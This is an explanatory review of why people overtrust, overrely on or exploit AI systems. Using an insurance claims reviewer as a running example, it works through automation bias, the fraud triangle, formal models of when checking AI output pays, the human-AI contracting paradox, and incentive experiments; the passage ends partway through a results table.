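# Incentives that lead people to overtrust or exploit AI

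## What overtrust and exploitation are, and how incentives produce them

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) often have an incentive to accept its output, whether or not it is right. Some don't check its answers because nobody pays them for the time it would take. Others use it to get money or credit they aren't entitled to. Researchers in human factors, economics, philosophy and the study of fraud have each described part of this behaviour, sometimes using different words for it. One hypothetical case can introduce the main terms.

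An insurer pays a reviewer a fixed sum for each claim she decides. For each claim, she sees the claimant's form, the supporting documents and an AI system's recommendation to pay or refuse. Accepting the recommendation takes her two minutes, while reading the documents to reach her own view takes twelve. The system is wrong on 5% of claims.

The ten extra minutes are her checking cost, meaning the time, effort or output a person loses by verifying an AI answer. Her private cost of error is the loss she bears from a mistake, excluding losses to the insurer or the claimant. Because the insurer seldom reopens a closed file, this cost is close to zero. The same fact gives her an opportunity, meaning a situation where the gain is within reach and detection or refusal is unlikely.

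### Believing too much and accepting too much

Overtrust is believing that an AI system is more reliable than it is. The reviewer overtrusts the system if she thinks it errs only once in a thousand files. Overreliance is the act of accepting AI output when one's own judgement or a check would have led to a more correct decision, whatever the effect on the reviewer's pay.

The distinction between trust and reliance goes back at least to 2004. Earlier research had variously treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the system, and reliance as a behaviour. They defined overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Other factors, including time and effort, also affect whether people rely on a system. In Lee and See's examples, people trust a system but leave it off because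 engaging it isn't worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that people may also have to rely on a system they trust little.

Suppose the reviewer has no false beliefs and knows that the error rate is exactly 5 in 100. Each check takes ten minutes, in which she could have closed five more files. She finds an error once in twenty checks, so each error she catches costs her the pay for a hundred files, and she gets nothing for catching it. She earns more by leaving the documents unopened.

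Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *When Thinking Pays Off*. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or makes the effort to work the problem out alone. Overreliance arises "even under perfect information", because a rational person will sometimes accept the AI's answer while knowing that her own would more likely be correct. How often this happens depends on how much effort the problem takes and what she stands to gain or lose, and it disappears completely only when the effort is zero. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result with a model in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. The problem occurs even when workers don't overestimate the AI, and it affects more workers when they do.

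*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) finds that definitions across several disciplines agree, among other things, that overreliance is typically unintentional and comes from misaligned trust or expectations. A reviewer who knows the error rate and skips the check on purpose doesn't fit that description well. But the paper also lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, so it differs from the account above mostly on how common the deliberate cases are. This matters for choosing a remedy, because publishing the true error rate may correct overtrust but won't help with a reviewer who already knows it.

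### Automation bias and the reasoned decision not to check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". The classic demonstration is a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

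Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias from strong automation bias. Suppose the claimant's policy contains an exclusion that contradicts the AI's recommendation, and the policy is one click away. If the reviewer never opens the policy, her bias is weak, which they liken to negligence. If she reads the exclusion and follows the recommendation anyway, her bias is strong. They require contradictory evidence to be within reasonable reach in both cases, so they don't count an error as automation bias when workload or bad design puts the evidence out of reach. They also set aside deference that an institution's incentives produce. It is debatable whether ten unpaid minutes put evidence out of reach, because that is little time to ask for in claims work but a lot given her pay.

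A reasoned decision not to check depends on how much time and effort checking takes and on what is at stake, so it changes when either changes. A bias should respond less to such changes. An observer cannot tell weak automation bias from a reasoned decision just by watching, because in both cases the reviewer leaves the documents unopened. Calling the reviewer careless also requires a standard for how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies one for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to the way operators divide their attention.

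The more practical test is to change the stakes and watch what people do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that did this. When money was at stake, participants were more likely to override AI advice and their accuracy improved, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI advice. The incentives therefore reduced only part of their reliance on AI.

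A pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, better separates overtrust from the wish to save effort. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own figure with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and spoiled a correct one 38 times. Saved effort cannot explain those 38 cases, because the experts had already done the work. But they may have been unsure of their own figures and deferred sensibly, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's actual performance, however confident the user is in her own. They are right about the definition, but deferring made estimates worse only slightly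 more often than it improved them, and sensible deference could still explain many of the individual cases.

The difficulty of verifying AI output and automation bias probably make each other worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, points out that automation bias also appears when people have only one task to attend to, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the output may contribute. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Its size does seem to vary with accountability, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and employers can change how accountable people are.

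### Two senses of exploitation

Exploitation takes two forms. In the first, a person uses AI as a tool for dishonest gain. For example, a claimant has an image generator add a dent to a photograph of his car and sends it to the insurer. In the second, a person deals with the AI directly and takes advantage of its cooperation. Suppose the insurer lets a chatbot settle small claims on the customer's word. A customer discovers that it never asks for receipts for claims below £50, and then invents a £49 loss every month. The insurer bears the loss, not the chatbot, and other customers share it through their premiums.

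The reviewer's conduct can also amount to exploitation in the first sense. If she marks each file "reviewed" and takes the fee for a review, she uses the AI to gain at the insurer's expense. She is less to blame if the insurer set the fee so low that nobody could make a living spending twelve minutes on each file. The insurer is then in effect paying for two-minute decisions, and most of the dishonesty lies with whoever describes them to claimants as human review.

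### Why it takes both an incentive and an opportunity

Auditors have a standard explanation of why trusted people steal, and it partly applies here. It comes from the criminologist Donald Cressey's work on embezzlers. According to the Open University's *Corporate fraud and criminal behaviour*, Cressey (1950) found three common factors: a financial problem the person could not share with others, an opportunity to commit the violation, and a way to rationalise it, such as thinking of oneself as a borrower. Later writers named this the fraud triangle. Wichita State University (2019) compares it to the fire-safety triangle of oxygen, heat and fuel, where removing any one puts the fire out.

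If the reviewer earned a salary with no quota, she could still skip the documents, but she would gain only the effort she saved. If she stayed on piece rates and a colleague reread a random tenth of her files, sending the bad ones back unpaid, she would have the same incentive but less opportunity. The motive to save effort never quite goes away, which is one reason to look closely at opportunity. None of this applies to a reviewer who simply overtrusts the AI, because she would skip the documents even on a salary and see nothing wrong with it.

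*Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* accepts the triangle as a logical reading of Cressey's research but finds it of limited relevance to practitioners. The meaning of "pressure" has also broadened. Cressey wrote about a secret money problem, whereas *The Fraud Triangle*, from AGA, an association of government accountants, treats pressure as another name for incentive. Under that definition, a piece rate counts as pressure even though it isn't secret. The triangle works as a checklist for judging an AI deployment, but not as a theory of who will cheat.

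Cressey studied embezzlers, so what AI changes on each side of the triangle is a matter of inference.

AI probably changes pressure the least. It doesn't affect a claimant's debts. But an employer who expects reviewers to work faster with AI may cut the fee per file, and then a reviewer who reads carefully loses a larger share of her income.

AI changes opportunity more. Making a convincing false invoice used to take skill or an accomplice, but a generator can now produce dozens in an afternoon. A system that pays without checking will keep paying until someone reprograms it. Software can also reduce opportunity. The reviewer's software can log how long each file stayed open, and if somebody reads the log, the insurer can learn things about her work that paper files never showed.

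*The "Fraud Triangle"*, from the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, gives "They don't pay me enough" as a typical rationalisation. People who use AI can also say "the system recommended it". The reviewer hardly needs an excuse for ordinary overreliance, because following the recommendation looks like doing her job. For outright cheating, a person can give an AI system a goal and let it choose the means. They can then gain from a wrong without having explicitly asked for it, which gives them plausible deniability. Experimenters have begun to test whether people take this opportunity.

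### Four questions to ask of any deployment

An assessor can learn most of what matters about the incentives around an AI system by asking four questions. The answers below are for the reviewer.

1. Who gains when someone accepts the output? The reviewer gains ten minutes, worth five more files. Her manager gains a shorter backlog.

2. Who pays when the output is wrong? A claimant pays for a wrong refusal, and the insurer pays for a wrong payout. The reviewer pays for neither.

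3. Who could notice? A claimant with a wrong refusal may appeal. A claimant with a wrong payout has every reason to keep quiet, so complaints will reveal one kind of error and hide the other. Only someone who rereads closed files would find both.

4. What does a check cost, and whom? It costs ten minutes, and under a piece rate the reviewer bears all of it. The insurer pays the same fee for a file whether she read it or not.

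Each answer points towards overreliance. The assessor has to ask the questions about particular people rather than "the company", because an act that benefits an employee may harm the company. Huang and colleagues model this by giving the worker and the institution separate benefits from success and separate losses from failure. In their model, handing the task to the AI can raise the worker's payoff while lowering the institution's. They also find that a more capable AI can leave the institution worse off, because it gives workers who are poor at spotting its errors a reason to stop doing the task themselves.

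The first answer can change if the manager starts to track how often the reviewer uses the system, because the reviewer then gains from being seen to accept its recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a 2025 paper on workers' concern for their image, shows formally that a worker whose evaluator rewards visible reliance will adopt AI recommendations even in a range of cases where doing so lowers her accuracy.

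### Ranking the evidence

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence on whether an incentive changes what people do, because chance decides who works under which incentive, leaving few other explanations for a difference in behaviour. Their usual weakness is realism. Holstein and colleagues assigned 180 people to three pay schemes and had them classify distorted photographs for at most £1.80. The experiment is good evidence on whether pay matters, but much weaker evidence on how much it would influence someone who needs to earn their rent.

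A staggered rollout within a firm comes second. Some teams get the tool or the pay rule months before others, and researchers compare the two groups during that gap. The work and the wages are real, but managers rarely pick the early teams at random.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, and counted the entries that all three marked as overreliance. These made up a sustained share of the incidents over a decade. Observational counts like this usually lack a comparison that would reveal the cause. The database also includes only reported incidents, and its entries cannot show whether the people involved overtrusted the system or had decided that checking was not worth it.

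Surveys can reveal motives that no record contains. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions. This is good evidence that people can rely on a tool without trusting it, but weak evidence of how many do, since people describe their own conduct imperfectly and their dishonest conduct even less accurately. Press reports are weaker evidence than surveys. They can establish that something happens, such as lawyers filing a brief with six citations that a language model made up, a case Ibrahim and colleagues mention, but the cases that reach the news are seldom typical.

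Formal models rank last as evidence of how people behave, however rigorous the proofs, because they show only what follows if people make trade-offs the way the model assumes. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert labels on 17 cases; with AI help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. Their model would lead us to expect this pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. They present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model's parameters and say explicitly that it is not meant to validate the model's causal claims.

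## Calculating whether it pays a person to check an AI's answer

Formal models can still show, from only a few quantities, how large a reward or loss would have to be for checking an AI's answer to be worthwhile.

### When accepting a worse answer pays

The choice that Holstein and colleagues model, between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem alone, comes from a framework by Bansal and co-authors. Five quantities decide which option is better for the person choosing:

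- γ (gamma) is her reward if the final answer is right.
- β (beta) is her penalty if it is wrong.
- λ (lambda) is what solving the problem costs her in time and effort, expressed in money.
- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right. The model uses the AI's stated confidence here and assumes that it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
- P_H is the probability that she gets it right on her own.

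If she accepts, she can expect P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. If she solves the problem, she can expect P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, because she bears the effort whether or not she turns out to be right. Accepting is at least as good for her when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much more being right is worth to her than being wrong. If she didn't mind the effort, she would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as she is. Because she does mind it, she will also accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than she is by up to λ/(γ + β).

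Suppose a worker would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. She gains 50p for a right answer and loses 50p for a wrong one, a difference of £1.00, and solving the problem herself takes effort worth 15p to her. Accepting the AI's answer pays if the AI's accuracy is above 0.90 − 0.15/1.00 = 0.75. It is, so she accepts. She saves 15p of effort but earns 10p less on average, which leaves her with an expected 30p instead of 25p. If each error costs her employer £20, the ten extra errors in every hundred cases cost it an average of £2 a case, while she gains only 5p.

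She would solve the problem herself if she had more than £1.50 at stake instead of £1. But if the AI were right 89% of the time, she would need more than £15 at stake. At that accuracy, the employer would also have less to gain from her effort, about 20p a case.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ (theta), for people who solve the problem themselves and get it right. The bonus raises a person's expected payoff from solving by P_H × θ, which exactly offsets her effort cost, λ, when θ = λ/P_H. In the example, that is 0.15/0.90, or about 17p. She then accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as accurate as she is. The bonus costs the employer 15p a case on average and saves it £2 in errors.

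A bonus that is too large causes the opposite mistake. At 30p, her threshold rises to 1.02, so she would refuse an answer even from an AI that was never wrong. The right amount is hard to set because effort and accuracy are difficult to observe and vary between people and tasks, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge. People can also collect the bonus by copying the AI's answer and claiming to have solved the problem themselves, as some participants did when the researchers tested the bonus.

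### Checking as inspection

Many reviewers don't solve the problem again. They look through the AI's answer for mistakes, and this changes the calculation because the effort is wasted whenever the answer was right. A check pays for the person doing it only if:

error rate × chance of catching the error × private loss from a missed error > checking cost

If a check costs 50p and catches 80% of errors, then at a 10% error rate it catches one error every 12.5 checks, so each catch costs £6.25. Checking pays for the reviewer only if she would personally lose more than that from a missed error. The threshold rises to £62.50 at a 1% error rate and £625 at 0.1%. The claims reviewer in the earlier example loses almost nothing when a mistake gets through, so checking wouldn't pay for her at any realistic error rate.

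Huang and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation, which they call the verification surplus. In their model, a worker who catches an error must then redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. Suppose she has £10 at stake, and redoing the task costs her £2 and succeeds three times in four. Catching an error is then worth £5.50 to her, not £10. At a 10% error rate, the 50p check brings her 44p on average, so she skips it. Under the simpler formula, the benefit would be 80p and she would check.

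They also show that small changes in a worker's ability or in the AI can cause abrupt switches between doing the task by hand, handing it to the AI and checking, and handing it over unchecked. The simpler formula shows how such a switch can do harm. A reviewer who loses £10 for each missed error will do the 50p check at an error rate of 7% but not at 6%. If the AI improves from 7% to 6%, she stops checking, and the number of wrong answers that get past her rises from 1.4 to 6 per hundred answers. A whole team wouldn't stop on the same day, since people differ in how quickly they work and how much they have to lose. But a manager who knows only that the AI has improved could easily miss that more errors are reaching customers.

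### The human-AI contracting paradox

An employer can give a worker a reason to check an AI's answers by paying her only for right answers. But she also gets paid when the AI is right and she did nothing. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon show that keeping people checking therefore becomes more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. Yin, Su and Li (2026) write in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the payments needed to prevent a worker from free-riding on the AI rise in inverse proportion to its error rate.

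A hypothetical firm loses £100 on every wrong answer that gets out. The check again costs the worker 50p and catches 80% of errors, and the firm pays her nothing for a wrong answer. Checking raises her chance of being paid by 80% of the error rate, so to cover the cost of checking, the payment for a right answer must be at least 50p divided by that increase. If she checks, the firm's cost is her expected pay plus the loss from errors she misses.

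| AI error rate | Pay per right answer needed to make her check | Firm's cost per case with a checker | Firm's cost per case with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £6.25 | £8.13 | £10.00 |
| 9% | £6.94 | £8.62 | £9.00 |
| 8% | £7.81 | £9.29 | £8.00 |
| 1% | £62.50 | £62.58 | £1.00 |

At a 10% error rate the firm should hire the checker. If the error rate falls to 9%, the firm's costs go up, so it would rather keep the less accurate system. At 8% the firm does better without a checker, even though 50p of her effort would prevent £6.40 of losses. At 1% the check would still prevent 80p of losses, but the firm would have to pay more than £62 to get it done, and a worker who never checked would collect £61.88 a case under the same scheme.

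These choices match the first two of three listed in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's partly AI-generated summary of the paper: relying entirely on AI and accepting occasional failures, preferring a less reliable system, and limiting or delaying the adoption of advanced AI. Despite the paradox, firms can still gain from better AI. The hypothetical firm loses when the error rate falls from 10% to 9%, but it gains a great deal when the rate falls to 1%. At 1% it no longer has the human check, which matters most if the £100 leaves out harm to other people.

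*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) showed that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may choose to invest less in AI reliability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. In this model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rents, meaning pay beyond what the employer would need to offer if it could see effort.

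Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) find a similar problem in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, without a change in the error rate. In their model, careful work always succeeds and minimal effort succeeds only sometimes. To get careful work, the employer must pay at least the extra cost of being careful divided by the chance that minimal effort fails. They assume that AI reduces the cost of minimal effort by more than it reduces the cost of careful work, so the extra cost of care rises. If it rises from 50p to 70p and minimal effort fails one time in ten, the minimum pay rises from £5 to £7. The employer may then replace well-paid jobs that require care with poorly paid ones that don't, even when the careful jobs create more value in total.

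All of these models start from workers who weigh effort against reward, so their agreement adds little evidence about real workplaces.

### Whether a cleverer pay scheme can help

Yin and colleagues ask whether any payment scheme based on accuracy can avoid the problem. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes her more likely to correct an AI error. The employer can see only whether her answers are right, not how much effort she made. Pay can depend on that record in almost any way, as long as more right answers never reduce it. This covers a fixed reward for each right answer, random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers' answers.

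The paper's first theorem covers linear schemes, in which each right answer adds a fixed amount to the worker's pay. It assumes that workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. If p is the AI's error rate, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Extra effort improves accuracy only when the AI has made a mistake, so the improvement is proportional to p. To keep the effort worthwhile, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate proportional to 1/p. A linear scheme has the same slope everywhere, and pay can't fall below zero, so a steep slope makes pay high for anyone whose answers are mostly right.

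A non-linear scheme can be flat at low accuracy and steep only near perfection. Under such a scheme, the slope at an accuracy of x must be at least C/(1 − x). Adding up that slope from zero accuracy gives the second theorem: for risk-neutral workers, expected pay must be at least C × log(1/p). The bound grows faster for workers who value each extra pound less than the one before. In both theorems, pay grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, which Yin and colleagues call incentive collapse.

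The two theorems have very different practical implications, though. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, C/p grows a hundredfold, while C × log(1/p) only triples. The logarithmic bound grows without limit as errors become rarer, but it grows slowly. Even at one error in a million, it is just six times its value at 10%, though actual schemes may far exceed this minimum.

The proof of the second theorem also requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the current rate and adjusts the rule to it can pay less. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1%, and the employer pays a single bonus of £111 for a batch of 100 cases if every answer is right. A worker who does the 50p check on every case earns the bonus 82% of the time, compared with 37% if she checks nothing. Checking every case therefore raises her expected pay by just over £50, which covers her £50 of effort.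 Checking only some of the cases is worse for her than checking all or none. Her expected pay is about 91p a case, compared with more than £62 when the employer pays for each right answer. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the employer can keep the pay per case roughly the same by using a batch of 1,000 cases and a bonus about ten times as large.

This scheme has serious drawbacks. A worker who checks everything still loses her whole bonus 18% of the time, and at low error rates she may wait months to learn whether she gets it. The employer also has to learn whether every answer in the batch was right. If someone else has to check them all, there is little point in paying the first person. The scheme makes sense only where mistakes are discovered without a second check, such as when customers reliably complain. So incentive collapse is a severe problem for the simple schemes that employers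 are likely to use, but the mathematics doesn't rule out every affordable scheme based on accuracy.

### What changes when the assumptions change

Much of Yin and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that payments can't be negative. If the employer can fine workers, it can pay much more for right answers than for wrong ones without offering a large reward. At a 1% error rate, a fee of 63p a case and a fine of £62.50 for each wrong answer are just enough to make the 50p check worthwhile for the worker. After fines, the employer pays about 50p a case. But at a 0.1% error rate the fine would have to be £625, and few people would accept that risk for 63p or be able to pay.

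Dismissal can be a larger threat than a fine. Suppose a reviewer's job is worth £5,000 more to her than her next best option, and one missed error in ten leads to dismissal. Each missed error then costs her £500 on average, so the 50p check is worthwhile if the error rate is at least one in 800. Professional discipline and legal penalties can add to her loss in the same way. The threat of dismissal works only if the job is better than the alternatives, and the employer usually has to pay for that. Fahn and colleagues find that employers pay well for careful work when workers have good alternatives, but prefer to pay little and accept less careful work when those alternatives are poor.

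The theorems also assume that workers know the AI's error rate. Someone who believes it is 5% when it is really 1% will check when her private loss exceeds £12.50, while someone who believes it is 0.1% won't check unless her loss exceeds £625. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect workers' effort as AI improves. An employer could get more checking by letting staff think the AI is worse than it is, but this is dishonest and probably wouldn't last, because a reviewer who expected to catch an error every 25 checks, as she would at a 5% error rate, would catch one only every 125 on average at 1%.

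If the employer can see effort, it can pay 50p for each check, and the paradox disappears. Software logs help only partly, since they can show that a document was open for ten minutes but not that anyone read it. Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant tasks with known AI errors, called sentinel items, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails naturally.

Yin and colleagues' model also leaves out professional pride, and the effect of pride depends on its kind. A reviewer who feels bad about missing a mistake loses more when she misses one, but that will rarely happen once mistakes are rare. If she instead dislikes signing a file she hasn't read, she feels that discomfort with every unread file. If avoiding it is worth 60p to her, she will do a check that costs 50p however accurate the AI becomes. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional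 norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true of the first kind of pride, but the model's theorems can't support the claim for either kind, because its workers care only about pay and effort.

There is also evidence that skilled professionals don't simply defer to good AI. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI on its own outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those with access to it performed about the same on average as those without. They tended to underweight its predictions relative to their own judgement. The study wasn't designed to measure whether pay makes radiologists check, so it doesn't refute the arithmetic, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who could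 save effort by accepting the AI's answer will do so.

### When not checking is right for everyone

Whether a check is worth doing at all depends on the total loss from an error, including losses to people outside the organisation, not just the private loss. If that total is £20, the 50p check is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 3% of the time. Below that rate, a reviewer who skips the check is doing what a fair-minded employer would want, and an incentive to check would only waste her time.

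The same substitution works in Holstein and colleagues' rule. If the total difference between a right and a wrong answer is £20, and solving the problem still costs 15p, the best threshold for everyone together is 0.8925. An AI that is right 89.5% of the time is slightly worse than the person, who is right 90% of the time, but the difference isn't worth her effort. Accepting its answer is still overreliance in the strict sense, so eliminating overreliance isn't always sensible. In this example, it is harmful only when the AI's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.8925, because she gains by accepting the answer but everyone together loses.

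An average error rate can hide cases that need checking. If an insurer's AI misreads 10% of handwritten claims and no typed ones, and one claim in ten is handwritten, the overall error rate is 1%. Checking every claim then pays the reviewer only if a missed error costs her more than £62.50, while checking only the handwritten claims pays if it costs her more than £6.25. Moehring similarly suggests fully automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and giving people the harder cases. This works only if the confidence is calibrated on the cases that the AI now decides alone.

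The formula also treats each error as separate, but software often repeats the same mistake. One check that uncovers a misread policy clause may lead to a correction that protects thousands of later claimants. A small random sample can therefore be worth checking even when checking every file would be a waste. Almost all the benefit goes to the insurer and its customers, so the insurer can't expect a reviewer on piece rates to check the sample unpaid.

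## Testing whether pay changes how far people rely on AI

The models predict that the more people gain from a right answer, the less willing they will be to accept an AI's answer over their own better one. Experimenters have tested this by varying how people are paid and recording how they use AI advice. The results differed with the quality of the AI. In one large experiment, where the algorithm was much better at the task than its users, pay for accuracy made people follow it more closely. In a later series, where the AI was nearly always wrong, pay for accuracy made people ask for its advice less often and override it more.

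### Counting mistakes in both directions

Suppose three reviewers each decide the same 100 insurance claims, with recommendations from an AI system that is right on 80 of them. The reviewers can only pay or refuse each claim, so rejecting a recommendation is correct exactly when the recommendation is wrong.

| Reviewer | Accepts right advice (of 80) | Accepts wrong advice (of 20) | Share of all advice accepted | Correct decisions (of 100) |
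|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 76 | 4 | 80% | 92 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Carla | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Anna and Ben each accept 80, but only Anna can tell which ones are wrong. Ben accepts 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and he rejects the other 4 wrong ones, so 68 of his decisions are correct. Carla, who accepts everything, gets 80 correct. Now suppose a bonus makes Ben reject advice twice as often without making him any better at spotting errors. He appears to overrely less, because he accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 16, but he also rejects 32 right ones instead of 16, and his correct decisions fall from 68 to 56.

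A count of accepted advice includes cases where the person would have given the same answer alone. To separate these out, *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. It measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

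For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's own figure and the AI's that she closes after seeing the AI's. If she guesses £60, the AI suggests £100 and she settles on £90, the weight is 0.75. Moving to £90 makes her estimate more accurate if the true figure is £100, but less accurate if it is £60.

None of these measures shows what happened before the decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Even someone who checks an answer can miss an error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly. Most experiments on pay have the same gap. When people stop accepting advice, they may have checked it or simply gone back to their own guess.

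### Pay when the algorithm is better than the person

Older research suggested that paying for accuracy could make people use good advice less. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of a study by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, cites experiments by Arkes and co-authors (1986) and Ashton (1990). In those experiments, financial incentives seemed to encourage people to make unproductive efforts of their own instead of relying on an algorithm.

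*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), the finished study, suggests the opposite. Almost 1,500 people, averaging about 25 years old, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. A third received no advice. The others made an estimate, saw an algorithm's figure and could then revise their own. Some read that the advice came from an AI algorithm, and others that it also drew on the judgement of five people who knew the city's property sector. Within each group, the researchers compared a fixed payment with pay for individual accuracy and with a tournament.

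Greiner and colleagues found that both incentive schemes made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. Among people with plain AI advice, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on the later ones. With an increase of 0.09, a person whose guess was €40 away from the algorithm's figure would move about €3.60 further towards it. The tournament had a slightly smaller effect, 0.06 to 0.07 after the first apartment. Mentioning human experts also raised reliance, mostly among people on fixed pay.

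It made sense to follow the algorithm more, because the best prediction of the true price from the two figures gave the algorithm's figure a coefficient of about 0.85 and the participant's own guess about 0.05. People with advice also made final estimates much closer to the true price than people without it. But the incentives mostly produced no statistically significant improvement in final accuracy, although the early abstract had claimed one. Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences in people's guesses and in how far they followed the advice hid the benefit.

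People spent most of the extra time on their first guess, before the advice appeared, but performance pay did not make that guess significantly more accurate under plain AI advice. As in the older experiments, the extra effort was unproductive, but this time performance pay also led people to give the algorithm more weight afterwards. It did not significantly change how credible they said the algorithm was, which suggests that pay can change reliance without changing trust much.

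### Pay when the advice is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested the opposite case in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions for which the language model giving the advice tended to make up answers. Several stronger models often got most of the questions right, so the experiments measure how people react to bad advice, not how accurate current AI is.

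In three of the experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without money at stake, then with it.

| | Advice on request | Advice on request, with the stakes repeated at every question | Advice always on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice (of six) | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | – |
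| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

When money was at stake, people in each experiment regained about a third of the accuracy they had lost from having access to the AI, but they still rarely admitted that they didn't know.

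In the experiment in the first column, participants with AI and money at stake lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 8 cents for those without AI. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, though only 17% of their answers were right. At that level of confidence, answering seems sensible, and it still would if the reward and the penalty were raised to $10 each, because the threshold would stay at 50%. Higher stakes might make people examine their confidence more carefully, but they would need some reason to doubt it. People don't follow the threshold strictly, though, since those without AI gave an average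 confidence of 37.7 and still answered about four questions in five.

It isn't clear how people managed to override the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If people had simply used a search engine when money was at stake, the money should also have helped those without AI. It did in the first of the three experiments but not in the other two, so searching is a less likely explanation for the whole effect. Some people probably half-remembered the right answer and were more willing to trust their own memory when a mistake cost them money.

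### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus for independent work by giving 180 participants five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. People and the AI did about equally well on ten of the photographs, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on the rest. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves on a screen that no longer showed it.

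In the baseline scheme, every right answer earned 6p. Under the flat bonus, a right answer earned 3p, plus another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the problem. Under the targeted bonus, the extra payment was 6p but available only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
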